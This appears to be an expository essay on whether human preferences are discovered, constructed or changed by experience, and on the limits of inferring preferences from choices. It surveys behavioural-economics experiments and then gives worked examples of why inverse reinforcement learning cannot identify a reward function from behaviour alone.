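Someone who eats plain yogurt every day for a week may like it more on Sunday than on Monday. They may have discovered a liking they already had, or developed a new one. Or they may have had no settled opinion of yogurt on Monday and made one up when a researcher asked for a rating. An observer trying to infer their preferences faces a different task in each case.

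### Discovery, construction and change

In preference discovery, the agent already has a utility function, and experience changes only its beliefs about that function. In preference change, experience changes the utility function itself, so Monday's rating and Sunday's can both be correct. In preference construction, the agent has no preference between two options until it chooses or experiences them, and the circumstances of the choice help determine which one it prefers.

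A rising rating fits all three accounts. Researchers can separate discovery from construction by giving people the same experience of a good but randomly assigning them different cues unrelated to its quality, such as an arbitrary price. If people are discovering existing tastes, the cue should matter less as they gain experience, and the groups' average valuations should converge. If they are constructing tastes, the averages may stay apart or drift further apart.

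It is hard to tell whether experience has changed a preference or revealed one, because researchers need evidence that the agent already had a settled preference. Suppose a woman has eaten yogurt for years and ranks it the same however she is asked. Then a bad pot makes her ill, and she can no longer face yogurt. Her preference has probably changed, since she already knew the flavor and it will be the same in the next pot.

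Ferreira and Gravel derive a test of whether the order of an agent's choices is consistent with the agent discovering its preferences. In their models, an agent knows its "definite" preference between two options once it has tried both. A viewer who chooses a comedy in January and a thriller from the same menu in March passes the test if thrillers were new to her in January. If she had already tried both genres by then, the reversal counts against discovery. The test is strict, because a single careless choice could make an agent fail it even if its tastes had not changed.

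### Plott's hypothesis and Slovic's umpire

The economist Charles Plott (1996) proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*. As Sugden (2024) explains in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, the hypothesis assumes that people have coherent preferences but do not always act on them, because biases can influence behaviour when a task is unfamiliar. It also assumes that, with enough experience and enough at stake, people arrive at "considered choices" that reflect their stable underlying preferences. Plott concluded that economists need psychology only to explain departures from rational choice.

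Daniel Kahneman objected to that division of labour in a 1996 comment. He compared it to a science of vision that explains illusions but treats accurate sight as needing no explanation. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance, and the same cue helps them judge distances correctly on a clear day. By analogy, consistent choices need explaining as much as inconsistent ones.

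The psychologist Paul Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, also rejects Plott's starting point. He borrows a joke from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler about baseball umpires. One umpire calls pitches as he sees them, so he may misjudge a real pitch, much as Plott's agents may misjudge a real preference. Another says that pitches "ain't nothing till I call them", and Slovic thinks the same is often true of preferences.

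Slovic's main evidence comes from experiments that he and Sarah Lichtenstein began in the late 1960s. In one, gamblers at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas considered a pair of bets. The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth 9 chips on average, and the gamblers chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87 per cent of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot.

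This pattern, called preference reversal, can cost people money. Suppose a gambler prices the safer bet at 10 chips and the long shot at 15 but would rather have the safer bet. An experimenter can sell her the long shot for 15, swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for 10. She has then lost 5 chips without playing either bet.

The argument that preferences are constructed starts from procedure invariance, the principle that an agent with a single ranking should report the same one under any two equivalent methods of asking. People report different rankings under different methods, and the differences run in a predictable direction. There is no special reason to think that any one method reveals the true ranking, so when the reported ranking of some options changes with the method, the method helps to create that ranking.

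Economists first challenged the evidence for preference reversals. In 1979 Plott and David Grether ran experiments designed to rule out thirteen possible objections, including that people behave oddly around psychologists, but the reversals persisted. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman later found that only 10 per cent of reversals came from circular preferences. In the rest, choosing and pricing gave different answers, mostly because people overpriced the long shot. People seem to give a money prize more weight when they must also answer with a sum of money. When researchers replaced cash with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, the rate of reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent.

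Someone who thinks experience reveals preferences can still argue that some methods of eliciting them are better than others, since people may have practised one method for money and be new to the other. Slovic reports that two teams eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But harsh penalties would teach people to be consistent even if they had no underlying ranking to discover.

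### Whether practice makes choices consistent

Many tests of Plott's hypothesis use pairs of gambles like these. An agent chooses between £30 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of £40, and then between a 25 per cent chance of £30 and a 20 per cent chance of £40. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice compares u(30) with 0.8 × u(40). The second compares 0.25 × u(30) with 0.2 × u(40), which are the same two quantities divided by four. An agent that maximises expected utility should therefore take the £30 option both times or the £40 option both times. Many people take the certain £30 and then switch to the gamble on £40, which violates the independence axiom, one of the assumptions behind expected utility.

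In *Learning in the Allais Paradox*, van de Kuilen and Wakker (2006) had 52 people choose from fifteen such pairs of gambles, and posted a record of every choice. Only half of the participants saw how their gambles turned out as they went along.

| Inconsistent pairs of choices | Round 1 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 12 of 26 | 6 of 26 |
| Without feedback | 18 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

Of the 20 people who received feedback and chose consistently in the last round, 13 took the riskier option both times and 7 took the safer one. This split fits the idea that they were uncovering different attitudes to risk, since they might all have converged on one answer if they had simply learned from the experiment which answer to give. But the groups were small, and some people might have learned to keep picking the riskier gamble after a few lucky wins.

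*The Impact of Learning by Thought on Violations of Independence and Coalescing* (Birnbaum and Schmidt, 2015) also supports Plott's view. When people faced the same problems in several rounds, their inconsistent answers and violations of independence became rarer. So did their violations of coalescing, the principle that two separate 10 per cent chances of £50 within a gamble are equivalent to one 20 per cent chance of £50.

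Other experiments support the opposite conclusion. If preferences emerge only with practice, a participant who faces many different problems may carry confusion from one to the next. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001), in *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory*, therefore argue for giving each person only one distinct problem for real money. Researchers can then detect inconsistency by comparing groups that faced different problems. They reviewed tests that used this design and found the same violations of the independence axiom as in earlier studies.

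Markets should be a favorable setting for Plott's hypothesis, because people repeat their decisions and lose money when they make mistakes. *Preference reversals and disparities between willingness to pay and willingness to accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2010) found that the gap between what people will pay for something and what they will accept to give it up shrank in repeated markets, but preference reversals did not. *Market experience eliminates some anomalies* (Braga, Humphrey and Starmer, 2009) found that a moderate amount of market exposure removed the usual reversal, and further exposure produced the opposite one. This is hard to reconcile with Plott's hypothesis, because people who are closing in on a coherent ranking should not develop a new inconsistency as they gain experience.

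### Prices that shape what people think a good is worth

People's choices can be consistent with one another and still depend on an arbitrary starting point. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked business students whether they would buy each of several goods for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then named the most they would pay. Those with numbers in the top fifth would pay an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet almost all the students valued the keyboard above a trackball, and a highly rated wine above a lesser one, so an observer who saw only how each student ranked the goods would not have noticed the number's effect.

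Later studies found smaller effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found only weak effects of arbitrary numbers on valuations of ordinary goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated one of the original experiments, in which people named a price for listening to an unpleasant noise, and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. A random number may therefore influence valuations less than the keyboard prices suggest.

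Market prices are a more realistic cue. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003), in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*, proposed the "shaping" hypothesis that people adjust their preferences in response to the prices they see. In a simple version, each person's next bid moves a fixed fraction θ of the way towards the last price. If θ is 0.25, someone who wanted 80p for an unpleasant task and saw a market price of 40p would ask for 70p next time.

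Tufano (2008), in *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, tested this question with a drink made of equal parts vinegar and Lucozade, a sweet energy drink. He randomly assigned 200 people to 32 small markets. Everyone drank a 30 ml sample and then stated how much money they would want for drinking 60 ml more. The middle bid set the price, and everyone who had bid less drank the mixture and was paid that price. Each market ran six times. Nobody could have seen this drink in a shop, and one person's disgust is weak evidence of how much another person will dislike it.

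If people were discovering how much they disliked the drink, the average bid should have stayed similar across markets, because people were assigned to them at random. In the first round, differences between markets accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in bids, about what random assignment would produce. By the sixth round they accounted for 57 per cent, because bids had become more alike within each market while the averages of different markets had diverged. Tufano also tried to influence the opening bids with arbitrary prices (5p, 25p and £1.25), a method Ariely and his colleagues had used, but found no significant effect.

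Bids can also move towards the price when people are correcting real mistakes. Suppose a lottery ticket is worth £5 to its owner, who asks for £7. If the market price is £6, she fails to sell and misses a gain of £1. She should ask for less next time, which brings her closer to her true value and to the price. If the price is £9, she sells anyway and has no mistake to correct, so any later rise in her asking price looks like shaping.

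In *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2015) report an experiment in which 204 people each took part in three lottery auctions of eight rounds. They arranged for some traders to face prices so high or so low that an ordinary misjudgement would cost them nothing, and those traders' valuations drifted towards the prices. When the researchers moved them into markets where mistakes did cost money, the effect sometimes weakened but did not disappear. Isoni and colleagues still think it too extreme to call preferences completely malleable. Their results are consistent with people having some kind of underlying preferences that outside influences can shift for a long time.

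### Values learned in one setting and used in another

People also judge an option by the alternative it was paired with when they learned about it. In *Two sides of the same coin*, Sophie Bavard, Aldo Rustichini and Stefano Palminteri (2021) had 800 people learn by trial and error which of two symbols earned more points. A win was worth 10 points in some pairs and 1 point in others. One symbol in each pair won 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent, so the two symbols were worth an average of 7.5 and 2.5 points in the 10-point pairs, and 0.75 and 0.25 in the 1-point pairs.

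The researchers then mixed the pairs. Offered a choice between the symbol worth 2.5 and the one worth 0.75, participants tended to pick the one worth 0.75. They behaved as if they had learned each reward on a scale set by its original pair:

relative reward = (reward − lowest reward in the pair) / (highest reward in the pair − lowest reward in the pair)

On that scale every win counts as 1 and every failure as 0, so the symbol worth 0.75 points gets a learned value of 0.75 and the symbol worth 2.5 points gets 0.25. A diner who learned that soup was the best dish at a poor canteen and fish the worst at a good restaurant could make the same mistake by choosing the soup when offered both. In the experiment, conditions that made the original learning easier also made the later errors worse. In 2024 Hernán Anlló and colleagues found the same dependence on context among 561 people in 11 countries.

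Here the researchers know the right answer, because more points are worth more money. On that reading, participants have a fixed goal but record their experience in a form that does not carry over well to new choices. Gaia Molinaro and Anne Collins (2023) suggest instead that people get some satisfaction from picking the better symbol of a pair, in addition to the points. If they value that satisfaction for its own sake, part of what looks like an error is a real preference.

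Srivastava and Schrater (2015), in *Learning What to Want*, go further and describe an agent that has no stored utilities at all. It remembers which options it found acceptable in each past context and which were on offer. Faced with a new menu, it recalls contexts with similar menus and works out how likely each option is to be acceptable now:

desirability of x = Σ [p(x acceptable | c) × p(x | c) × p(c | menu)] / Σ [p(x | c) × p(c | menu)]

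The sums run over remembered contexts c. Here p(x | c) is the chance of seeing x in context c, and p(c | menu) is the chance that the present menu brings c to mind.

Suppose a viewer has accepted comedies on 90 per cent of family evenings but on only 20 per cent of evenings alone, and has accepted thrillers half the time in both settings. Comedies turn up equally often in both contexts, so the p(x | c) terms cancel. If tonight's menu makes him three times as likely to recall family evenings as evenings alone, the desirability of a comedy is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725, and he prefers it to a thriller at 0.5. If the menu instead makes him three times as likely to recall evenings alone, the desirability of a comedy is 0.375 and he prefers the thriller.

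Adding a documentary to the menu could therefore switch his choice from thriller to comedy, if documentaries had been offered only on family evenings. An observer would record a violation of the weak axiom, even though the viewer's memories had not changed. Srivastava and Schrater show that the model produces an ordinary ranking for some histories of choice, so an economist could describe the agent with a utility function that the agent does not have.

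The model counts a choice even if the agent originally picked something because it was closest to hand. It explains less about how an agent first comes to find anything acceptable. Srivastava and Schrater mention biological signals, such as an infant's reaction to an injection, and guidance from parents and others, but they leave social learning out of their tests.

### Whether choosing changes liking

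In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm had people rate household appliances, choose one of two they had rated similarly, and rate them all again. Ratings of the chosen appliance tended to rise and ratings of the rejected one to fall. Psychologists explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting attitudes. Someone who has turned down a good toaster can feel better by deciding it wasn't so good. For decades, researchers treated this wider gap between the ratings as proof that choosing between things changes how much people like them.

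Keith Chen and Jane Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that the gap between people's ratings of the chosen and rejected options can grow after a choice even when no preference changes. For example, half of a group might truly value poster A at 6 and poster B at 4, while the other half values them the other way round. Everyone is a little careless at first and rates both posters at 5. When they choose, 80 per cent take the poster they truly like more. They then rate both posters again, accurately. The chosen poster is now 2 points ahead for the 80 per cent and 2 points behind for the other 20 per cent. The average gap has grown from 0 to 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 points, although everyone's tastes stayed the same. It grew because the choices contained information about tastes that the first ratings had measured badly.

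Chen and Risen confirmed the point by having some participants rank the items twice before choosing anything. The gap between the item they later chose and the one they rejected still grew from the first ranking to the second, so the choice could not have caused it.

Researchers have since measured the effect in ways that avoid this flaw, for example by comparing people who chose after the first ranking but before the second with people who chose after both. A 2021 meta-analysis by Maya Enisman and colleagues combined 43 such studies and found an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. So choosing does seem to change liking, though the older experiments could not show it. The change may be brief. In experiments on how preferences shift during a difficult decision, the preferences had returned to their starting point a week later in one case and within 15 minutes in another. People may adjust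 their preferences to get through a decision without carrying the adjustment into the next one.

### Learning values and learning about values

The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell distinguish between learning values and learning *about* values. The Q-learner described earlier does the first, since rewards adjust its numbers and so its behaviour. The office worker who uses Bayes' rule does the second, since she has beliefs about how much she likes a dish, and those beliefs can be right or wrong. Wentworth and Lorell argue that people learn in this second way. As evidence, they point out that someone who tries a thing and finds it dull will say "I thought I wanted X", which expresses a belief about a value and not just a change of urge.

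They treat reward as evidence about what a person values, rather than as the thing the person values. They imagine someone who tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, enjoys the taste and concludes that escamoles are good. Then she hears that they are ant larvae, feels disgusted and lowers her estimate. She raises it again when she hears that they are healthy, without feeling any pleasure, because she already believes that she values health. Finally, she realizes that she would feel disgust at putting any insect in her mouth. Her disgust is therefore weak evidence about escamoles in particular, so she partly restores her earlier estimate. Statisticians call this last step explaining away, and a simple reward learner cannot do it.

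In the comments on their post, one reader objected that "learning about" something implies that there is a fact one's beliefs approach over time. The reader agreed that desires shift as people learn and think, but doubted that they converge on anything. Another asked where values come from, as opposed to beliefs about them, and was uneasy with the idea of "real values". The reply was that a person's values are many separate things, and that some of the person's estimates of them may represent something real while others may not, just as someone can have detailed beliefs about the location of a dog that does not exist. According to the same reply, though, nobody yet understands what makes an estimate represent something real. So when people say they were wrong about what they wanted, that is good evidence that they have beliefs about their values, but weak evidence that those values existed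 beforehand.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul raises a problem for agents who try to work out their values in advance. Some experiences, such as tasting durian for the first time, teach people what something is like in a way no description could. Others, such as becoming a parent, may also change what people care about. Paul argues that would-be parents cannot assign a utility to having a child before living through it, so they cannot choose by comparing expected utilities in the usual way. Even if they could foresee their later preferences, they would have to decide whether to act on those or on their present ones.

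Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), replies that she can be uncertain about her utilities as she is about anything else. She can assign probabilities to the possible values of parenthood, perhaps with help from what other parents report, and use them to calculate an average. To handle the change in what she cares about, he proposes giving weight to both her present and future selves. Suppose she now rates parenthood at 3 and childlessness at 7, but as a parent would rate them at 9 and 4. If her future self gets a weight of w and her present self 1 − w, parenthood is worth 3 + 6w and childlessness 7 − 3w, so parenthood is better when w is above about 0.44.

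The averaging works well for durian, but for parenthood, the sum requires a 9 for the later self to mean the same as a 9 for the present one. The zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, so Pettigrew needs some further way to put the two selves' utilities on one scale. Neither that scale nor the right value of w can be inferred from either self's choices.

### Whether there is a fixed target to infer

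If Plott is right, an observer has one utility function to look for and should give more weight to practised choices than to early ones. But waiting for choices to become consistent may not be enough, because Delaney and colleagues show that they can settle into a consistent ranking that differs from the agent's underlying one.

If a viewer's tastes change, there is a different utility function to estimate at each date. An observer who pools the viewer's choices from 2016 and 2026 may recover a ranking that the viewer never held. If the observer can also influence tastes, as a recommender can by deciding which films to show, it may make its estimate true by acting on it.

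If experience creates preferences, unlimited data would show what the agent does in each context but would not single out one context as showing what it really wants. Some comparisons would still stay the same across contexts. Nearly all of Ariely's students valued the better wine above the worse one, whatever number they had started from. An observer could confidently infer that ranking but would have no basis for saying what either bottle was worth to a student.

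Kahneman defended a position between these in 2015 emails to the economist Robert Sugden, who later published them. He wrote that choices depend on context, but that people often feel one context expresses their "true self" better than another. He had informally asked people whether they would buy a theatre ticket after losing one they had already paid for, and after losing the same amount in cash. People asked about the lost ticket first often switched from not buying to buying when asked about the cash, while those asked about the cash first said they would buy in both cases. Kahneman inferred that people regarded their answer about the cash as more truly theirs.

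Kahneman did not think this always worked. When people gave conflicting answers to a problem that described the same outcomes as lives saved or as lives lost, seeing the conflict left them "dumbfounded", with no sense that either answer was the real one. In his view, an observer can look for a true preference where the agent endorses one context over others, but will find none otherwise. Sugden doubts that even these endorsements are stable, because people's views about which self is the true one may depend on when they are asked.

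## What choices reveal when the agent already knows its tastes

Suppose an agent has a single, stable utility function, knows what it is, and has correct beliefs about what each action will lead to. This is the easiest case for an observer, because the agent never chooses something just to find out whether it likes it. Some limits on what an observer can infer apply even here, and false beliefs, biases and unfinished learning raise further problems.

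### From purchases to a utility function

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a single utility function that rises with the amount of each good can explain all of a shopper's observed purchases if and only if they pass a consistency test similar to Samuelson's weak axiom. The test uses a finite list of the prices she faced and the baskets she bought. The list contains a contradiction, and so fails the test, if it includes a cycle of purchases in which she could have afforded each basket when she bought the one before it, at least once with money left over.

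Suppose tea costs £1 and cake £2 in the first week, and the prices are reversed in the second. A shopper who buys one tea and four cakes in the first week spends £9, when four teas and one cake would have cost £6. If she then spends £9 on four teas and one cake in the second week, when the other basket would have cost £6, she has contradicted herself. A shopper who buys the same two baskets in the opposite order spends £6 each week, when the other basket would have cost £9. Her purchases are consistent, so a utility function fits them. But she never bought a basket when the other cost the same or less, so the observer cannot tell which she prefers.

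More purchases would narrow the possibilities, but they do not guarantee that the observer's estimates approach the right utility function. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) point out in *Recovering Utility* that research on revealed preference has mostly examined which data are consistent with rational choice, rather than whether the utility function can be recovered from the data. They show that even when a theory allows only one utility function (up to the choice of units), an observer can fit ever larger sets of choices with a sequence of functions that converges to the wrong one.

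A simplified version of one of their examples uses the earlier ice-cream utilities of 0 for nothing, 5 for vanilla and 8 for chocolate. Dividing these by 10 and adding 1 gives 1, 1.5 and 1.8, which represent the same preferences over gambles. Dividing by 100 before adding 1 gives 1, 1.05 and 1.08, and dividing by 1,000 gives 1, 1.005 and 1.008. Every estimate is correct, but the series approaches 1, 1 and 1, which would describe an agent that does not care about ice cream.

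Chambers and colleagues avoid such problems by studying bets that pay money. A bet that pays £10 if it rains and £5 if it stays dry should be better than one that pays £8 and £4, whatever the agent's attitude to risk. They prove that, for many standard theories of choice under uncertainty, this restriction is enough to ensure that as the observer's picture of the agent's preferences becomes accurate, so do the estimated utilities and the estimate of how likely the agent thinks rain is. The agent can make mistakes, provided it remains clearly more likely to pick the better bet. Films and meals are harder because they have no such objective ranking.

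### How people read each other's choices

People often infer preferences from a single choice. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who orders a boxed lunch containing an eggplant sandwich and a cookie. If the other boxes also had cookies but no eggplant, she probably likes eggplant. If hers was the only box with a cookie, she may have put up with the sandwich to get the cookie.

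The model assumes that people choose according to a softmax rule and uses Bayes' rule to infer their preferences from their choices. Suppose each kind of candy is worth either 1 or 2 to someone, and the observer initially gives candy X a 40 per cent chance of being worth 2. If the person takes X over one other candy, the chance rises to 51 per cent. If they take it over two others, it rises to 56 per cent. If every bag on offer contains X, it stays at 40 per cent, because the person would have got X whichever bag they chose.

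To test the model, Jern and colleagues gave 85 students cards showing 47 choices by hypothetical people. About half the students saw choices between bags of candy and ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for candy X. The model's ranking correlated at 0.98 with the students' average ranking. The other students saw choices between sets of electric shocks and judged how well the person tolerated shock X. The correlation was 0.90 when the model ranked people by how well they tolerated X in itself, and 0.93 when it ranked them by how likely X was to be the shock they minded least.

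One version of the model used only the probability of each choice for someone who liked X best. It did badly, with a correlation of −0.51 for candy. Someone with only one bag to choose from will take it whether they love X or hate it. The students understood this, but they ranked choices with a single bag below choices in which every bag contained X, although neither reveals how much the person likes X. In a later experiment, students did not expect other people to maximise their utility perfectly.

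*The Child as Econometrician* applies similar reasoning to experiments in which children watch a character called Squirrel take the same kind of toy from a container five times. If the container holds only that kind, his choices reveal nothing about what he likes. If it also holds other kinds, he would be unlikely to pick the same kind five times unless he preferred it.

The candy experiment had no real choosers, so it shows that people's inferences about tastes resemble the model's, but not how accurate those inferences are. The choices were also isolated, so the students didn't have to work out whether a person wanted an option for itself or for what it would lead to.

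### Two fields, nearly one model

In the 1980s economists began using dynamic discrete choice models to infer preferences from sequences of decisions. In 1987 John Rust modelled when to replace a bus engine. Replacing it costs money now but may prevent higher costs later. Computer scientists began developing inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) more than a decade later. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both literatures and find that the two fields reached nearly the same mathematics with different aims.

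Economists mainly want to predict what people would do if circumstances changed. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied too little for past data to show what a large cut would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred drivers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax. They calculated that lowering the car tax and raising the fuel tax could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Computer scientists more often want a machine to do something that people can demonstrate but struggle to specify, such as scrambling an egg.

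The two fields also explain randomness in choices differently. In the economists' model, which extends McFadden's, the agent always picks the best option, but its choices look random to the observer, who cannot see the random term that the agent sees. In the usual IRL model, the agent deliberately randomises because it receives a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its choices are.

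Consider the earlier viewer who chooses between a drama with a Q-value of 7 and a comedy with a Q-value of 6. With β at 1, both models have her pick the drama 73 per cent of the time. They also agree on how much it is worth to her to have this choice:

V = ln(e⁷ + e⁶) ≈ 7.31

In the economists' model, she gains the extra 0.31 because she can switch to the comedy on evenings when she is in the mood for one. In the IRL model, picking the comedy 27 per cent of the time lowers her average Q-value to 6.73, but the entropy bonus adds 0.58, for a total of 7.31. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the models agree whenever the economists' random terms follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, with an average of zero and the right spread. Both models then give the same Q-values and choice probabilities in every state, so no one could tell them apart from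 a record of states and actions.

Rawat and Rust find the economists' account more natural, since it is unclear why people would care about the entropy of their own behaviour. But an observer trying to recover the reward function faces the same difficulty under either model.

### Why different rewards produce the same behaviour

Softmax choices reveal only the differences between Q-values, as the earlier viewer's did. If β is 1 and π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, then

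ln [π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

In a one-off choice, not knowing how high the Q-values are would matter little, because adding the same constant to every option's value doesn't change the choice. It matters more in a sequence of choices, because the unknown constant can differ from state to state, and each state's value affects how attractive it is to go there.

To see what this allows, assign any number h(s) to each state, and define a new reward function:

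R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s)

E is the average over the action's possible outcomes. The agent gains the discounted h of the next state and loses the h of the current state.

Write V(s) for the value of being in a state before choosing, as in the 7.31 above. Suppose that the new reward lowers the value of each state by h(s), so that V′(s) = V(s) − h(s). The Q-value of an action then comes to

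R(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s) + γE[V(s′) − h(s′)] = Q(s, a) − h(s)

The terms in h(s′) cancel, so the value of every action available in a state falls by the same amount, h(s). This is consistent with the state's value falling by h(s), and it leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Computer scientists call this change to the reward "potential-based shaping".

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that two reward functions produce the same softmax behaviour in a given environment only if they differ in this way. Counting the unknowns shows why. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the observer has only n(k − 1) independent facts. That leaves n unknowns, one value of h for each state.

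At one extreme, the observer can set h(s) equal to V(s), which makes the reward for each action ln π(a | s). An agent with this reward needs no foresight, because every state has the same future value. Yet if a chess master or a saver follows the softmax model, this reward fits their behaviour exactly as well as the true reward does.

More demonstrations do not help with this problem. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They show that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is now the number of demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations halve the typical error. But their measure of error does not count changes in the reward that leave behaviour the same.

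### An agent that stays or moves

A small example shows what can go wrong. An agent lives in one of two states, A and B, and can "stay" or "move" at each step. It receives 1 whenever it is in B and 0 whenever it is in A, whichever action it takes. Its discount factor γ is 0.9. The observer picks h(A) = 0 and h(B) = 10, which gives a second reward function:

| State and action | Next state | True reward | Equivalent reward |
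|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | A | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 |
| A, move | B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| B, stay | B | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0 |
| B, move | A | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −9 |

Under the true reward, the agent likes being in B, whereas under the equivalent reward it enjoys the trip to B, gets nothing from being there, and hates leaving.

Under the true reward, being in B is worth 1 more than being in A, because the agent collects 1 there and has the same two destinations to choose from in either state. After one step of discounting, heading for B is therefore worth 0.9 more than heading for A. Under the equivalent reward, being in A is worth 9 more than being in B. Moving from A to B gives a reward of 9 now but lowers the discounted future value by 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so moving is better than staying by 0.9. Moving from B to A gives a reward of −9 and raises the discounted future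 value by 8.1, so staying is better by 0.9. Under both rewards, a softmax agent moves from A and stays in B 71 per cent of the time.

Suppose we change state A so that "stay" leads to B and "move" leaves the agent in A. State B works as before. The real agent still wants to be in B, so it now favours "stay" in A, again 71 per cent of the time. An observer who relied on the equivalent reward would predict the opposite. Under that reward, choosing "move" in A earns 9, and the agent can now collect it at every step, for a total value of 9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90. The predicted agent therefore chooses "move" forever, and if it started in B, it would accept a loss of 9 to get back to A. A machine trained on this reward would spend its time in A, which is worth nothing to the agent it was supposed to copy.

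The prediction fails because the observer has assigned the 9 to the action "move". If the observer had assigned it to going from A to B, "stay" would earn the 9 in the rewired world and the prediction would be right. As Cao and colleagues explain, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that shaping that depends on the state the agent actually reaches leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment. But the observer cannot tell from the agent's choices in the original world which part of the reward to assign to the destination, because "move" from A always led to B there.

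### Ways to restore identification

**A known anchor.** Economists often assume that they already know the reward for one action in each state, which they call an anchor or normalising action. This supplies one fact per state, exactly the number missing. Kang sets out the calculation step by step. Since ln π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the anchor action a* gives an equation in which only the state values are unknown:

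V(s) = R(s, a*) + γE[V(s′)] − ln π(a* | s)

Suppose the observer knows that the reward for staying is 0 in A and 1 in B, and sees the agent stay 28.9 per cent of the time in A and 71.1 per cent in B. The equations are V(A) = 0 + 0.9V(A) + 1.24 and V(B) = 1 + 0.9V(B) + 0.34, so V(A) is about 12.4 and V(B) about 13.4. The observer can then use the choice probabilities to work out the Q-value of moving in each state, and subtract the discounted value of the next state. This gives the correct rewards for moving, 0 from A and 1 from B.

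Researchers often set the anchor's reward to zero in every state. If the observer assumed that staying had a reward of 0 in both states, the same calculation would produce the misleading table of 0, 9, 0 and −9. The example supports two claims about the anchor. Kang calls it a normalisation rather than a restriction, because some reward function will always satisfy it and fit the behaviour. Rawat and Rust warn that it is "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor can ruin predictions about a new environment.

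Some anchors are easier to defend than others. In the bus-engine study, the anchor is engine replacement, whose cost the model specifies in advance. Rawat and Rust also describe work by Peter Lee and colleagues (2026) on people who read fiction in instalments. There the anchor is quitting, which is always an option, and it is reasonable to assume that someone who has quit gets nothing more from the story. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* generalises anchoring by fixing the average reward of a mixture of actions in each state, instead of the reward of a single action.

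Cao and colleagues prove that observing an agent act on the same reward function in two sufficiently different environments identifies that function up to a constant. The rewired world is different enough from the original. To explain the choices in both, a wrong reward would have to equal the true one plus γE[h(s′)] − h(s) in the original world, and the true one plus a similar term, with some function k in place of h, in the rewired world. Nothing has changed in B, so h and k must match. The destinations in A have swapped, so both equations can hold only if h(A) = h(B). The extra term is then the same for every action and has no effect on behaviour in either world.

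This method assumes that the agent's reward stays the same, that the agent has adapted fully to both environments, and that the observer knows how each environment works. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that observing one agent in a changing environment is enough, instead of two agents, if the agent's reward is fixed and it adjusts to the changes.

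Small differences between environments are of limited use. If the only change were that "stay" in A slipped to B once in every hundred attempts, the observer could still identify the reward in theory, but would have to detect an effect about a hundredth as large as in the rewired world, and sampling error could hide it. Cao and colleagues note more generally that how precisely the observer can estimate the reward depends on how different the two environments are.

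An observer who can design the environments does much better. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates differences between reward functions that no environment could expose, such as the choice of units, from those that some other environment would reveal. It gives a procedure for an observer who can put the agent in any environment. The number of environments needed to estimate the reward to a given precision grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, so going from a thousand states to a million roughly doubles that part of the requirement.

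An agent's choices don't reveal tastes she can never act on. A commuter may hate rain, but if none of her choices affects the weather or how much the rain bothers her, she will choose the same things as someone who loves it. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes a formal result of this kind for variables outside the agent's control.

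**Different planning horizons.** Observing two agents with the same tastes but different discount factors can also separate the two explanations. A second agent with a γ of 0.5 moves from A 62 per cent of the time if it has the true reward. If it has the equivalent reward, it moves 99 per cent of the time, because it gives much less weight to ending up in a worse state. Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows both discount factors. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify the discount factors as well.

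Two agents who differ in patience but not in taste are hard to find. A student and a pensioner, for example, may plan over different periods, but they probably also like different things.
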